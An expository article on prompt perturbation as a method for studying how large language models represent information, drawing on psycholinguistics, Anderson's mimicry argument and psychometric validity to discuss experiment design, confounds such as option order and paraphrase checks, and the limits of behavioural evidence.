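# Prompt perturbation as a method for studying representational structure in large language models, compared with experiments on human subjects

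## What prompt perturbation is and what it is meant to reveal

Prompt perturbation is a method for studying how large language models organise information internally. A researcher changes the prompt in a controlled way, records whether and how the model's answers change, and infers the internal organisation from the pattern. Most of the designs come from experimental psychology.

English grammar calls for "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", because the verb agrees with "keys". The paraphrase "The keys for the cabinet" also calls for "are", but "The key to the cabinet" changes the meaning from several keys to one and calls for "is". A language model that continues the three phrases with "are", "are" and "is" behaves as expected if it tracks whether the subject is singular or plural. A model that continues with "are" every time may only be favouring a common word. If the paraphrase changes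 the answer, something in the wording other than the number of keys is affecting it.

The paraphrase is a nuisance variation, which should not change the answer if the claimed structure exists. The switch from "keys" to "key" is a diagnostic variation, which should change the answer in a predicted way if the structure exists. An experiment needs both because a model that never changes its answer passes every nuisance test, and a model that changes its answer at random will sometimes pass a diagnostic test.

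Three prompts settle little, however. A model would also produce "are", "are" and "is" if it matched the verb to the first noun in the sentence, whatever that noun's grammatical role. So researchers add prompts for which the rival rules predict different answers:

| Prompt | If the verb follows its subject | If it follows the nearest noun | If it follows the first noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are |
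| The keys for the cabinet | are | is | are |
| The key to the cabinet | is | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are | is |
| The cabinet that the keys | are | are | is |

Only the last prompt separates the subject rule from the first-noun rule. The table also shows that whether a change of wording is nuisance or diagnostic depends on the rule being tested. Changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" should do nothing if the verb agrees with its subject, but should flip the answer if it agrees with the nearest noun. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested an early neural network on sentences of this kind, including pairs such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy", where a single function word determines which noun the next verb agrees with.

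### From prompt to answer

A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current large models, every layer updates the list at each position, partly by drawing on the lists at earlier positions. In "the keys to the cabinet", the upper-layer list at "cabinet" can therefore carry information about "keys". Researchers call these lists activations or hidden states. The model uses the final layer's list at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training, stay fixed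 throughout, so researchers can make a controlled comparison of two prompts.

Picking the next token usually involves chance. The model draws from the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest candidates. With a score z for each token and a temperature T, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose "are" scores 2 points higher than "is" and no other word has a real chance. At a temperature of 1 the model picks "are" about 88% of the time. At 0.5 the figure rises to 98%, and at 2 it falls to 73%. The formula breaks down at 0, where by convention the model always takes the token with the highest score.

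A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where its answer should always be the same. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the way servers process many users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and a different order can give a slightly different sum because computers round as they go. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's responses can change with batch size and with the number and version of the processors. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows.

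Experimenters cannot set the temperature on many of the newest commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out of their requests, and the models' thinking cannot be switched off. According to LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many companies' models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept a temperature setting while its reasoning is on. Other models accept the setting, but it has no effect. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a guide for programmers, lists Google's Gemini among these, and an experimenter who does not know this could mistake sampled answers for fixed ones. In either case, one answer to a prompt may differ from one answer to its paraphrase even when the paraphrase had no effect, so the experimenter has to know how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

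### Representations and their structure

A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the model uses to produce its behaviour. The second condition matters because activations can carry information that does not affect the answer. Activations can also change with little visible effect on the text. In one experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers told models to think about a concept, or not to think about it, while writing an unrelated sentence. All the models tested represented the concept more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to.

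Representational structure means the relations among representations, such as which items the model codes as similar and which distinctions it preserves. In a simple case, Linzen and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural, and then examined the list of 50 numbers it had learned for each word. The direction in which these lists varied most corresponded almost perfectly to whether a noun was singular or plural. The network had no labels for the nouns and no access to spelling, such as a final "-s", so it learned the distinction from the way nouns and verbs occur together. The distinction may have been so clear because the task could hardly be done without it, so this result is not a reason to expect every distinction in a general-purpose model to lie along a single direction.

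Prompt perturbation investigates representational structure by changing a model's input and observing its output. If a model gives reliably different answers to "keys" and "key", its activations must differ somewhere, since it computes the answers from them. Behaviour alone rarely shows what form the difference takes. The model might have a general code for grammatical number that serves all nouns, or it might store many separate associations between particular nouns and verbs. Prompts with rare or invented nouns would help to distinguish these possibilities, because stored associations should fail on words that were rare or absent in the training data.

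### From psycholinguistics to machine psychology

Psychologists cannot observe mental representations directly either, so they have long designed tasks in which different representations would lead to different behaviour. Subject-verb agreement is a standard example. English speakers mostly choose the right verb form even when other nouns come between the verb and its subject, and linguists take this as evidence that people represent a sentence as a hierarchy of phrases rather than a string of words.

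Linzen and colleagues applied this argument to neural networks. They drew about 1.35 million problems from Wikipedia, reserved about 1.21 million of them for testing, and used most of the rest to train an LSTM, an older type of network that takes in words one at a time and carries a hidden state forward. The network chose the wrong number for the verb in only 0.83% of cases. But a version given only the common nouns of each sentence still made only 4.2% errors, so most sentences were too easy to reveal much about the network's grasp of grammar. The informative cases were those in which the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, because a rule of agreeing with the nearest noun would get all of them wrong. The network got 6.5% of these wrong with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones. With four misleading nouns between the subject and the verb, its error rate was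 still only 17.6%.

This network was trained directly on the grammatical number of verbs. Networks trained only to predict the next word did far worse on the hard sentences, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to learn agreement. But *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) cites later work in which networks did learn agreement this way.

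Futrell and colleagues proposed treating neural language models like participants in a reading experiment. Instead of reading time, they measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word in its context. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. One of their experiments started from the sentence "As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office." The opening "As" signals a subordinate clause, so a main clause has to follow. If a model keeps track of this while it processes the subordinate clause, "As" should lower the surprisal of "the nurse walked into the office" and raise the surprisal of a full stop after "textbook".

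Across 23 sets of sentences, all four networks assigned lower surprisal to the main clause when the sentence opened with "As". Only two also assigned higher surprisal to ending the sentence without a main clause. For the other two, "As" made a main clause more likely but not compulsory. A single overall score for grammar would have hidden this difference. It is less clear why the networks differed. Futrell and colleagues suggest that full command of the construction takes either a lot of training text or built-in grammatical structure. But one of the two networks that failed was trained on roughly nine times as much text as the ordinary LSTM that succeeded, so the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation.

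Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) named the wider programme in *Machine Psychology*. Machine psychology studies the relation between a model's inputs and outputs through experiments modelled on those in psychology and other behavioural sciences, without necessarily examining the network's internals. It covers reasoning biases, social behaviour and learning as well as language, and it borrows techniques such as priming. Hagendorff and colleagues reason that if a system has representation X, it should show behaviour Y, and otherwise behaviour Z. This inference is good only if nothing else would produce Y, which is why they emphasise control conditions. They are much warier of asking a model about itself. Answers to personality questionnaires, for example, shift so much with the prompt that they describe a model under a particular prompt rather than the model in general.

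Holtzman and Tan (2025) give the most forceful defence of this method in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*. Language models are trained rather than programmed, so nobody knows in advance everything they can do, and Holtzman and Tan argue that prompting them is behavioural science. They note that prompting works on models of any size and yields claims that further prompts can refute. Their examples include work on GPT-4 and shift ciphers, which replace each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 could decode text in such a cipher but had trouble encoding text in the same one. Models also did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with other shifts. This unevenness suggests that the models depend heavily on familiar text rather than applying a general procedure for shifting letters.

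Holtzman and Tan also argue that a model's sensitivity to wording is useful to scientists because it shows which features of the input matter. Critics take the same sensitivity as a reason to distrust prompting, since small changes of wording can change a model's answers drastically, and Holtzman and Tan concede that this is a nuisance for engineers. Their argument is sound, but sensitivity helps only when the experimenter can tell an effect of the wording from chance variation. They count it as an advantage that models can be made almost deterministic, which is now more true of models that researchers run on their own machines than of the leading commercial ones.

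Their case is also stronger for conclusions about a model's capabilities than for conclusions about its representations. They borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of analysis, which are what a system computes and why, the representations and processes it uses to do so, and the physical machinery that carries them out. They think prompting excels at showing what a system computes. Representational structure belongs to the second level, where they expect prompting and the study of a model's internals to meet. Prompting has an impressive record of discovering capabilities, but that record does not show that it can identify representations on its own.

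### Robustness, improvement and inference

People vary prompts for several reasons, and the same data can serve all of them. Robustness testers check whether a model's answers stay the same when a prompt is reworded, and they count any change in the answer as a fault. Prompt engineers look for the wording that gives the best results, often without caring why it works. Other researchers vary prompts to infer representational structure, which requires predicting which changes will affect the answers and in which direction.

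*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference. Three small models, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The sentence pairs, decoding procedure and output format stayed fixed, and only the instructions varied. One version was neutral, and the others drew attention to support, conflict or missing information. An engineer would look at the models' accuracy, and a robustness tester at the share of pairs whose label changes with the instructions. Kim and colleagues compute that share, and also how much more often a model answers "contradiction" under the conflict-oriented instruction than under the neutral one. The second measure shows the direction of the change, which researchers need to make inferences about structure.

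Even a change in the predicted direction is not enough to show how the model codes the relation between the two sentences. An instruction that stresses conflict may raise the number of "contradiction" answers by suggestion alone, however the model codes that relation. To support a claim about the coding, the experiment would need to predict a result that suggestion alone would not produce, such as which pairs should change their label and which should keep it.

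Some researchers also vary prompts to make a model imitate people of different backgrounds or opinions. In that work the model stands in for human participants, so its responses have to match theirs. Researchers who use prompt perturbation are studying the model itself, so they treat a difference from human behaviour as a finding.

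## Stating the claim and the evidence it needs

A researcher asks a language model which of two numbers is larger, varies the numbers across many prompts, and concludes that the model represents numbers by size. That conclusion could mean any of four things, and each requires more evidence than the one before it.

1. The answers depend on a condition. They change when the numbers change, by more than they vary when the prompt stays the same.
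2. The answers follow the pattern that a given structure predicts. If the model places numbers on a slightly blurred scale, for instance, it should be less certain about 49 and 51 than about 41 and 59.
3. A probe can read the information from the activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, and here it would recover how large each number is.
4. The model uses that information to answer. If a researcher changes the size coded in the activations, the answer should change to match.

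We can call these claims dependence, pattern, readability and use. Prompts alone can support dependence and pattern, but they cannot establish readability or use, because those are claims about the activations. As with "keys" and "key", a reliable change in the answers shows that the activations differ, but not that the difference encodes size.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, similarly divides evidence into behavioural, representational and mechanistic, and treats mechanistic evidence, which concerns whether the model uses the information, as the strongest. The order is not strictly logical, though, because a model can use information in a form that a particular probe misses, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. In a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello, researchers could recover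 the board with simple linear probes only when they labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

### Marr's levels of analysis

Marr's three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register, are another way to describe how much a claim commits a researcher to. At the computational level, the register adds, which explains why the order of the items never affects the total. At the algorithmic level, one register might store prices as decimal digits and another as binary digits, and each would need its own rule for carrying. At the implementation level, gears or transistors perform these operations.

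Holtzman and Tan think prompting works best at the computational level. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place behavioural experiments mainly at the algorithmic level, because psychologists have long inferred mental representations and processes from reaction times, errors and judgements of similarity. Errors are especially useful for telling algorithms apart, because algorithms that give the same correct answers tend to fail in different ways.

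One example comes from models that take images as well as text. A system that processes several objects at once, and codes colour and shape as separate features, should sometimes attach a feature to the wrong object. It might report a red circle when shown a red square and a blue circle. The models do make such errors, and make more of them when the objects' features are easier to mix up. Researchers also have a practical reason to work from behaviour, because companies keep the activations of many leading models private. Outside researchers are therefore in roughly the same position as psychologists before they could record from the brain.

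Behavioural experiments can also test hypotheses at the computational level. Ku and colleagues discuss a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% when the answer was 29. The researchers had predicted such gaps because the model was trained to predict text, and such a system should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. The number 30 is presumably more common than 29. The level of analysis therefore depends on the hypothesis, and the same answers can bear on hypotheses at several levels. The result also means that when researchers study numbers by prompting, an apparent effect of a number's size may be an effect of how often it appears in text.

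### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images in a picture-like form or as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the question. A representation produces no behaviour until some process operates on it, so an experiment always tests the two together. A different representation, paired with a process that compensates for the difference, can produce the same behaviour.

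The proof is short. Let E be the process that encodes a stimulus S, T the process that transforms the resulting internal state, and D the process that turns the final state into a response. The response is then D(T(E(S))). Now let f translate every state of this theory into a state of a rival theory, with no two states sharing a translation, so that an inverse f⁻¹ can translate back. The rival encodes S as f(E(S)). Give it the processes

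T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹ and D* = D ∘ f⁻¹,

where the operation on the right comes first. Each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, so

D*(T*(f(E(S)))) = D(T(E(S))),

and the two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. If each step of the rival takes as long as the step it copies, they predict the same reaction times as well.

In the simplest case, under one theory the model codes plural subjects as +1 and singular subjects as −1, and answers "are" whenever the code is positive. Under the other, the signs are reversed and the model answers "are" whenever the code is negative, so no prompt could distinguish the two theories.

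Anderson showed that the rival process can be quite natural, even though translating back and forth at every step looks contrived. In one well-known task, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. In a picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. In a propositional theory, the mind stores a list of lines, lengths and angles, and changes the value for the letter's orientation in equally small steps. Both theories predict that larger tilts take longer, and in Anderson's view, rotating a grid in small steps is no less arbitrary than changing a number in small steps.

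Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support these conclusions. He disputed the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, and held that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. The proof does depend on that assumption. If a theory gives "47" and "74" the same code, no later process can recover the difference, so the theory cannot explain a model that responds differently to the two numbers. Behaviour can therefore rule out representations that lack a distinction on which the answers depend. It is much weaker evidence about the format in which a system stores the distinction, or about which items lie close together, because a process can compensate for differences in either. A researcher who has only prompts can claim more confidently that a model distinguishes two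 items than that it arranges them along a line.

### A worked example of two rival mechanisms

A model might decide which of two numbers is larger by encoding each as a quantity and picking the greater one. Or it might compare their digits from left to right, as a dictionary orders words, and choose based on the first digits that differ.

These mechanisms agree on every pair of two-digit numbers. There are 90 such numbers and hence 4,005 pairs, and an experimenter could test them all, with perfect results, without learning which mechanism the model uses. A pair of unequal length separates them at once:

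| Numbers compared | By quantity | By digits from the left | By length, then digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 and 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 52 and 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 9 and 12 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| 9.11 and 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.11 |

Suppose the model answers 12 to the third pair. A defender of the digit theory can amend it so that the longer number wins and the digits matter only when the lengths are equal. The amended rule, in the last column, matches the quantity rule on all positive whole numbers and fails only on decimals. A second amendment fixes this by applying the rule to the part before the decimal point and then comparing the decimals one digit at a time. This procedure orders numbers correctly, so correct answers can no longer show whether the model uses it or a code for quantity.

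The experimenter then has to look at the model's errors or certainty. Comparing 49 with 51 and comparing 41 with 59 both involve the leading digits 4 and 5, so the two comparisons should be equally hard under the digit procedure. On a blurred scale of quantity, 49 and 51 should be harder to compare because they are only 2 apart instead of 18. Testing this difference would distinguish the two mechanisms better than collecting thousands more correct answers.

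Experiments have distinguished rival mechanisms in the same way. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study of language models, including the early model BERT, that judged whether one sentence followed from another. A model can do well at this task by answering "yes" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. The researchers wrote new cases in which that shortcut gave the wrong answer, and the models' accuracy fell below 10%, when guessing would have given 50%.

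### Simplicity, prediction and internal evidence

One reply to Anderson is to prefer the simpler theory. A model could answer all 4,005 two-digit comparisons by giving each number an arbitrary code and looking up the larger number in a table. The ordering would then be in the table, not in the codes. Few people would choose this theory over the far simpler one that the model represents numbers on a scale of quantity.

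But simplicity can conflict with efficiency. Anderson noted that simplicity favoured a single propositional code for words and pictures, while efficiency favoured separate codes for spatial, verbal and abstract information, since well-designed computer languages have special formats for different kinds of data. Simplicity is an especially risky guide to language models, which have room for many special-purpose rules. Van Duijn and colleagues cite research in which models did arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, each covering a narrow numerical pattern, instead of one general algorithm, so a simpler theory based on a single number scale would have been wrong about those models.

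Predicting new cases is a better test. The lookup table has no entry for three-digit numbers, whereas a scale of quantity extends to them without change. A theory that predicted the answer to a new prompt also deserves more credit than one revised afterwards to fit it. Anderson accepted this but said the credit goes to the representation and the process jointly. He also stressed that his argument does not make theories untestable. Many pairs of representation and process predict the wrong behaviour, and a result that refutes one pair also refutes every other pair that makes the same predictions.

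The most direct reply is to look inside the system. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that when rival programs produce the same behaviour, evidence for one over another has to concern the states between input and output. Anderson allowed that physiological data could settle the imagery debate, but he thought decisive data unlikely because neuroscientists had nothing like direct observation of an image or a proposition in the brain.

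Language models are far easier to inspect than human subjects. A researcher who has a model's parameters can check intermediate states that Anderson could only postulate. The researcher can record every activation for any prompt, change some activations and run the prompt again, and so can test separately whether information can be read from the activations and whether the model uses it. The results still need interpretation. A powerful probe may learn to work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model, and, as Ku and colleagues stress, a pattern in the activations need not help to cause the behaviour.

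### Kinds of validity

Psychologists have separate names for the different ways in which a measurement can succeed or fail. Each corresponds to a test that a prompt experiment would have to pass:

| Property | Meaning | Test in the number experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Repeating the measurement gives the same result | Repeated runs and trivially different prompts give the same answer for a pair |
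| Internal validity | The condition under study causes the difference, and nothing that varies along with it does | The effect survives when the numbers swap places and when they are equally common in text |
| External validity | The result holds beyond the cases tested | The effect recurs with the other numbers, wordings and models that the claim covers |
| Construct validity | The measurement captures the property it is said to measure | The answers fit many predictions of a size scale, including predictions of no effect |
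| Convergent validity | Different methods for measuring the same property agree | Numbers that the model finds hard to compare also get high ratings for closeness in size |
| Discriminant validity | The measurement does not track properties from which it should differ | The results do not simply follow how familiar a number is or how many digits it has |

Reliability is the easiest to mistake for validity. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored how attracted the daters were to each other. The model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. The model and the raters had apparently both mistaken negative phrasing for a sign of rejection. Two methods can agree because they share a fault, so convergent evidence is stronger when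 the methods have little in common.

Construct validity matters most when no single outcome can define the property being measured. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, illustrate this with an invented test meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Scores on the test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation fits anxiety, but it would also fit academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Without these last two results, academic ambition would remain a possible explanation.

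Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws that connect a property to other properties and to observations a nomological network. The claim that a model has a scale of quantity would need such a network, even a sketchy one. It might predict that nearby numbers are harder to compare, that "forty-seven" behaves like "47", and that the names of the objects being counted make no difference. If such predictions keep failing, the researcher can no longer claim that the prompts measure a scale of quantity. A single failure is harder to interpret, because when two tests of the same property disagree, either test or the idea of the property may be at fault.

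They also treat construct validity as a matter of degree, and show how to put rough limits on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity, so at most 84% is due to it. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a relevant laboratory problem, a lower limit for that share is 36%. This limit is tentative because it depends on how well the laboratory problem measures creativity. A researcher could report the result of a prompt experiment as a similar range, with the same caveat about the lower limit.

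Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place reliability and validity on a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Every score reflects both the property being measured and the method used. In one set of animal data they reanalysed, the activity wheel used to measure hunger influenced the scores more than the animals' hunger did. Hunger measured in the wheel correlated at 0.87 with thirst measured in the same wheel, but at only 0.48 with hunger measured by a different apparatus.

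In a prompt experiment, the answer format is part of the apparatus. Suppose a model rates numbers from 1 to 7, once for size and once for familiarity. If it favours certain ratings for certain numbers whatever the question, the two sets of scores will look related. To detect this, the researcher needs at least two properties and two methods, such as size and familiarity, each measured by ratings and by forced choices. The scores can then be correlated across numbers, where the original method correlated them across people. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

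- Two measures of the same property by different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
- That correlation should exceed the correlation between different properties measured by different methods.
- It should also exceed the correlation between different properties measured by the same method.
- The relations among the properties should show the same pattern whichever methods the researcher compares.

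The first requirement concerns convergent validity, and the others concern discriminant validity. Psychologists often fail to meet such standards themselves. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test their measures against a nomological network, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Borrowing an established human test therefore does not guarantee a valid prompt experiment, even if the test suits a language model.

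### Validity frameworks for language models

Recent work applies these ideas to language models, which raise some problems that human testing does not. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studies how to estimate capabilities from scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Social scientists usually estimate capabilities from test scores with latent factor models, which explain the correlations between many scores by a few unobserved abilities. With language models, the main factor often stands for the number of parameters. Large models beat small ones on most tests, so scores on two tests can rise together even when the tests have little else in common.

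Kearns therefore builds size into the analysis. His structured capabilities model assumes that size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, and it allows for measurement error. When fit was adjusted for complexity, it fitted public leaderboard results better than ordinary latent factor models. It also predicted scores on unseen tests better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. In prompt perturbation studies, two measures can likewise appear to converge across a group of models merely because the group includes large and small ones. Comparing items within one model avoids this problem. Kearns's method estimates capabilities from behaviour, however, so it does not show how any one model represents anything.

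In another framework, *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) ask when a model's resemblance to people can help to explain human thought. One of their requirements also applies to studying the model itself: researchers have to state a linking hypothesis about how a model's output corresponds to the quantity they want to measure. For a puzzle about patterns of digits, they could ask the model to choose an answer, compare the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, or examine its activations. A strong result under one linking hypothesis may weaken or disappear under another, so choosing the hypothesis after seeing the results would make it easier to find support for almost any structure. Shah and colleagues also recommend judging a model on the contrasts that separate rival theories, since a good average fit can hide a failure on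 those items.

Pita discusses language models used as measuring instruments to label texts for social scientists. In one study he reviews, the model applied the moral category "authority" 96% more often than human coders did. With worked examples added to the prompt, it applied the category to the same texts 38% less often than the coders did. As a remedy, he proposes breaking a category into the parts that its theory specifies. For moral concern about care, these include whether the text presents someone as suffering and whether the author treats the suffering as morally relevant. The model scores each part separately and identifies the words that support the score, and an explicit rule combines the scores.

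This makes errors easier to trace, and a prompt experiment could likewise test each part of a claimed structure separately. The approach does not fully solve the problem of shortcuts, because the researcher still cannot see how the model produces each partial score, and the words the model points to may not be the ones that determined the score.

Van Duijn and colleagues consider support for a capability strong when behaviour survives changes to the prompt, the relevant information is present in the activations, and the model uses that information. In their survey of the literature, they rarely found all three together. Most of the evidence is behavioural for every ability they consider, from understanding language to tracking other people's beliefs. Evidence from activations is strongest for models of the world, but it comes mostly from narrow settings such as board games. They found almost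 no such evidence for agents, which use language models to take actions over many steps.

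## Designing the prompt variations

Almost any edit to a prompt changes several things at once. Replacing "keys" with "key" changes the subject from plural to singular, but also changes how common the phrase is and perhaps how many tokens it takes up. Much of the work in designing a prompt experiment is finding out what else an edit has changed and adding prompts that vary those things separately.

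The edits in common use fall into five kinds, shown here on the question "Which is larger, 49 or 51?"

| Kind of change | Example | What it can reveal | What it may change by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format or option order | "Which is larger? (A) 51 (B) 49" | A habit of choosing one label or position | How the text splits into tokens |
| Paraphrase | "Which of 49 and 51 is the greater number?" | Dependence on particular words | Emphasis, formality, order of mention |
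| Single-word minimal pair | "Which is smaller, 49 or 51?" | Whether that word controls the answer | How common the wording is |
| Altered fact | "Which is larger, 49 or 59?" | Whether the distance between the numbers matters | The digits, and how familiar the numbers are |
| Preceding context | The same question after ten others with the answer 51 | Carry-over from earlier text | Prompt length, and hints about the expected answer |

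### Format and option order

A format change alters the presentation of a question, such as its punctuation or the labels and order of its options, without changing its content. It is a nuisance variation for almost any claim about representations. If the answers change with the format, the experiment is partly measuring the presentation.

Takemoto asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, labelling the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that the models' preferences resembled human ones in several respects. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave the same scenarios to Llama 2 7B, a small open model, but labelled the outcomes "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model's apparent preferences reversed on almost every moral dimension, and it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

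A model that always chooses (B) should show no moral preference, but the analysis found strong ones because the scenarios were unbalanced. The outcome that favoured the larger group was Case 1 three times as often as Case 2, so a habit of choosing one label looked like a preference about how many people to save. To correct this, Oh and Demberg regenerated the scenarios so that each attribute was equally likely to come first or second, a method psychologists call counterbalancing. On the new set, two versions of the model OLMo chose Case 2 in 96% and 99% of scenarios, and their preferences on many dimensions were close to zero, as they should be for a model that mostly ignores the content.

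Counterbalancing removes position bias from the average, but individual answers may still depend on position. Llama 3.1 70B chose the two labels about equally often, yet it changed 19% of its answers when the two scenarios swapped places and 37% when only their labels swapped. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, because the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.6. Repeating the original prompt would have shown how many answers changed by chance alone.

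Format changes can also alter how a tokenizer divides the text. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had models count repeated letters and checked the token count under every tokenizer, since some tokenizers pack several repeated characters into one token. More tokens do not always make a task harder. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) found that seven open models counted random strings more accurately than common words, although the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. But the strings were also easier to tell apart, so this comparison too changed two things at once.

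### Paraphrase and checks on meaning

A paraphrase is a fair test only if it preserves the question's content, and researchers should establish that before they look at the tested model's answers.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, describe one way of doing so. Their benchmark, ProtectionBench, has 285 short scenes in which a person or animal faces little risk while an object nearby is about to suffer damage. The model says which it would deal with first. To check whether the results depended on wording, the researchers took these steps:

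1. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each prompt once without answering it. Its instructions were to keep the physical facts, the numbers and the order of the two available actions, and to add no hazards, moral rules or third options.
2. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, independently compared each rewrite with its original. They judged whether it had the same meaning, kept the same constraints, was natural English and differed substantially in wording.
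3. The researchers dropped a rewrite if either judge rejected it on any of these points. They repaired none of the rejects and ignored the tested models' answers when selecting. This left 262 prompts, which still covered all 34 physical situations in the benchmark.
4. The researchers read 50 paraphrases themselves and found no changes of meaning.

The paraphrases had to differ substantially in wording because a smaller change, such as moving one comma, keeps the meaning but tests almost nothing. The researchers also had to choose them without considering the tested models' answers, because otherwise they could have kept the paraphrases that happened to support their conclusion.

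The procedure has weaknesses, though. GLM 5.3 Flash was both a judge and one of the four models tested on the paraphrases. If the 50 paraphrases were a random sample, finding no errors among them is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. A paraphrase can also keep its meaning while changing something else that affects the answer. In one accepted example, the original introduces a spaniel before a watercolour painting and the paraphrase reverses the order, so a change in the answer could have come from the wording or the order.

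The rate at which models put the person or animal first changed by between −5.6 and +2.1 percentage points, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. For one model, Jev 1.13, the interval ran from −22 to +10 points, so the experiment could not rule out a large effect of wording on that model. Li and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the rewrites they tested.

### Single-word minimal pairs

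In a minimal pair, two prompts differ in a single word or grammatical form, which leaves few possible causes for a difference in the answers. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park et al., 2025) uses stories that linguists had written for human readers. One version of a story says "Rob was washing the dishes" and the other says "Rob washed the dishes". Several sentences later there is a loud noise. People are more likely to attribute the noise to the dishes if the washing was still going on. The seven models tested were too, although most of them attributed the noise to the dishes much less often than people did.

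The gap between models and people was larger when the question was more direct. After reading that Lena ran down the stairs, both models and people correctly accepted 88% of the time that she was downstairs. After reading that she was running down the stairs, models accepted only 18% of the time that she was not yet downstairs, compared with 71% for people.

The models may not represent an unfinished event as unfinished, or they may be responding to the rarity of "was washing", since stories usually report events of this kind in the simple past. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that rarity may explain some of the effects they found. To separate these explanations, the experiment would need another version of each story with an equally unusual verb form that describes a finished event.

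### Altered facts

Changing a fact in a scenario is usually a diagnostic variation, so it needs a matching edit that doesn't change the correct answer. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) removed a piece of supporting evidence from a question and measured the probability its models gave the supported answer. That probability fell in 90–97% of cases, by 0.29 to 0.61 on average. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing an irrelevant paragraph changed it by less than 0.015 on average. Without this comparison, a critic could attribute the drop to the text having changed at all.

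Li and colleagues altered details of their scenes to find out why models so often put a person or animal ahead of an object in danger. In one scene, a cat jumps down from a table onto a thick carpet while a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor. One variant replaces the cat with a rubber ball. In another, the cat falls from a high balcony towards stone while the cup drops towards a padded box. Jev 1.13 put the living creature first in 79% of its answers to the main scenes, but in every variant it chose whichever side faced the greater damage, so it probably can compare physical risks.

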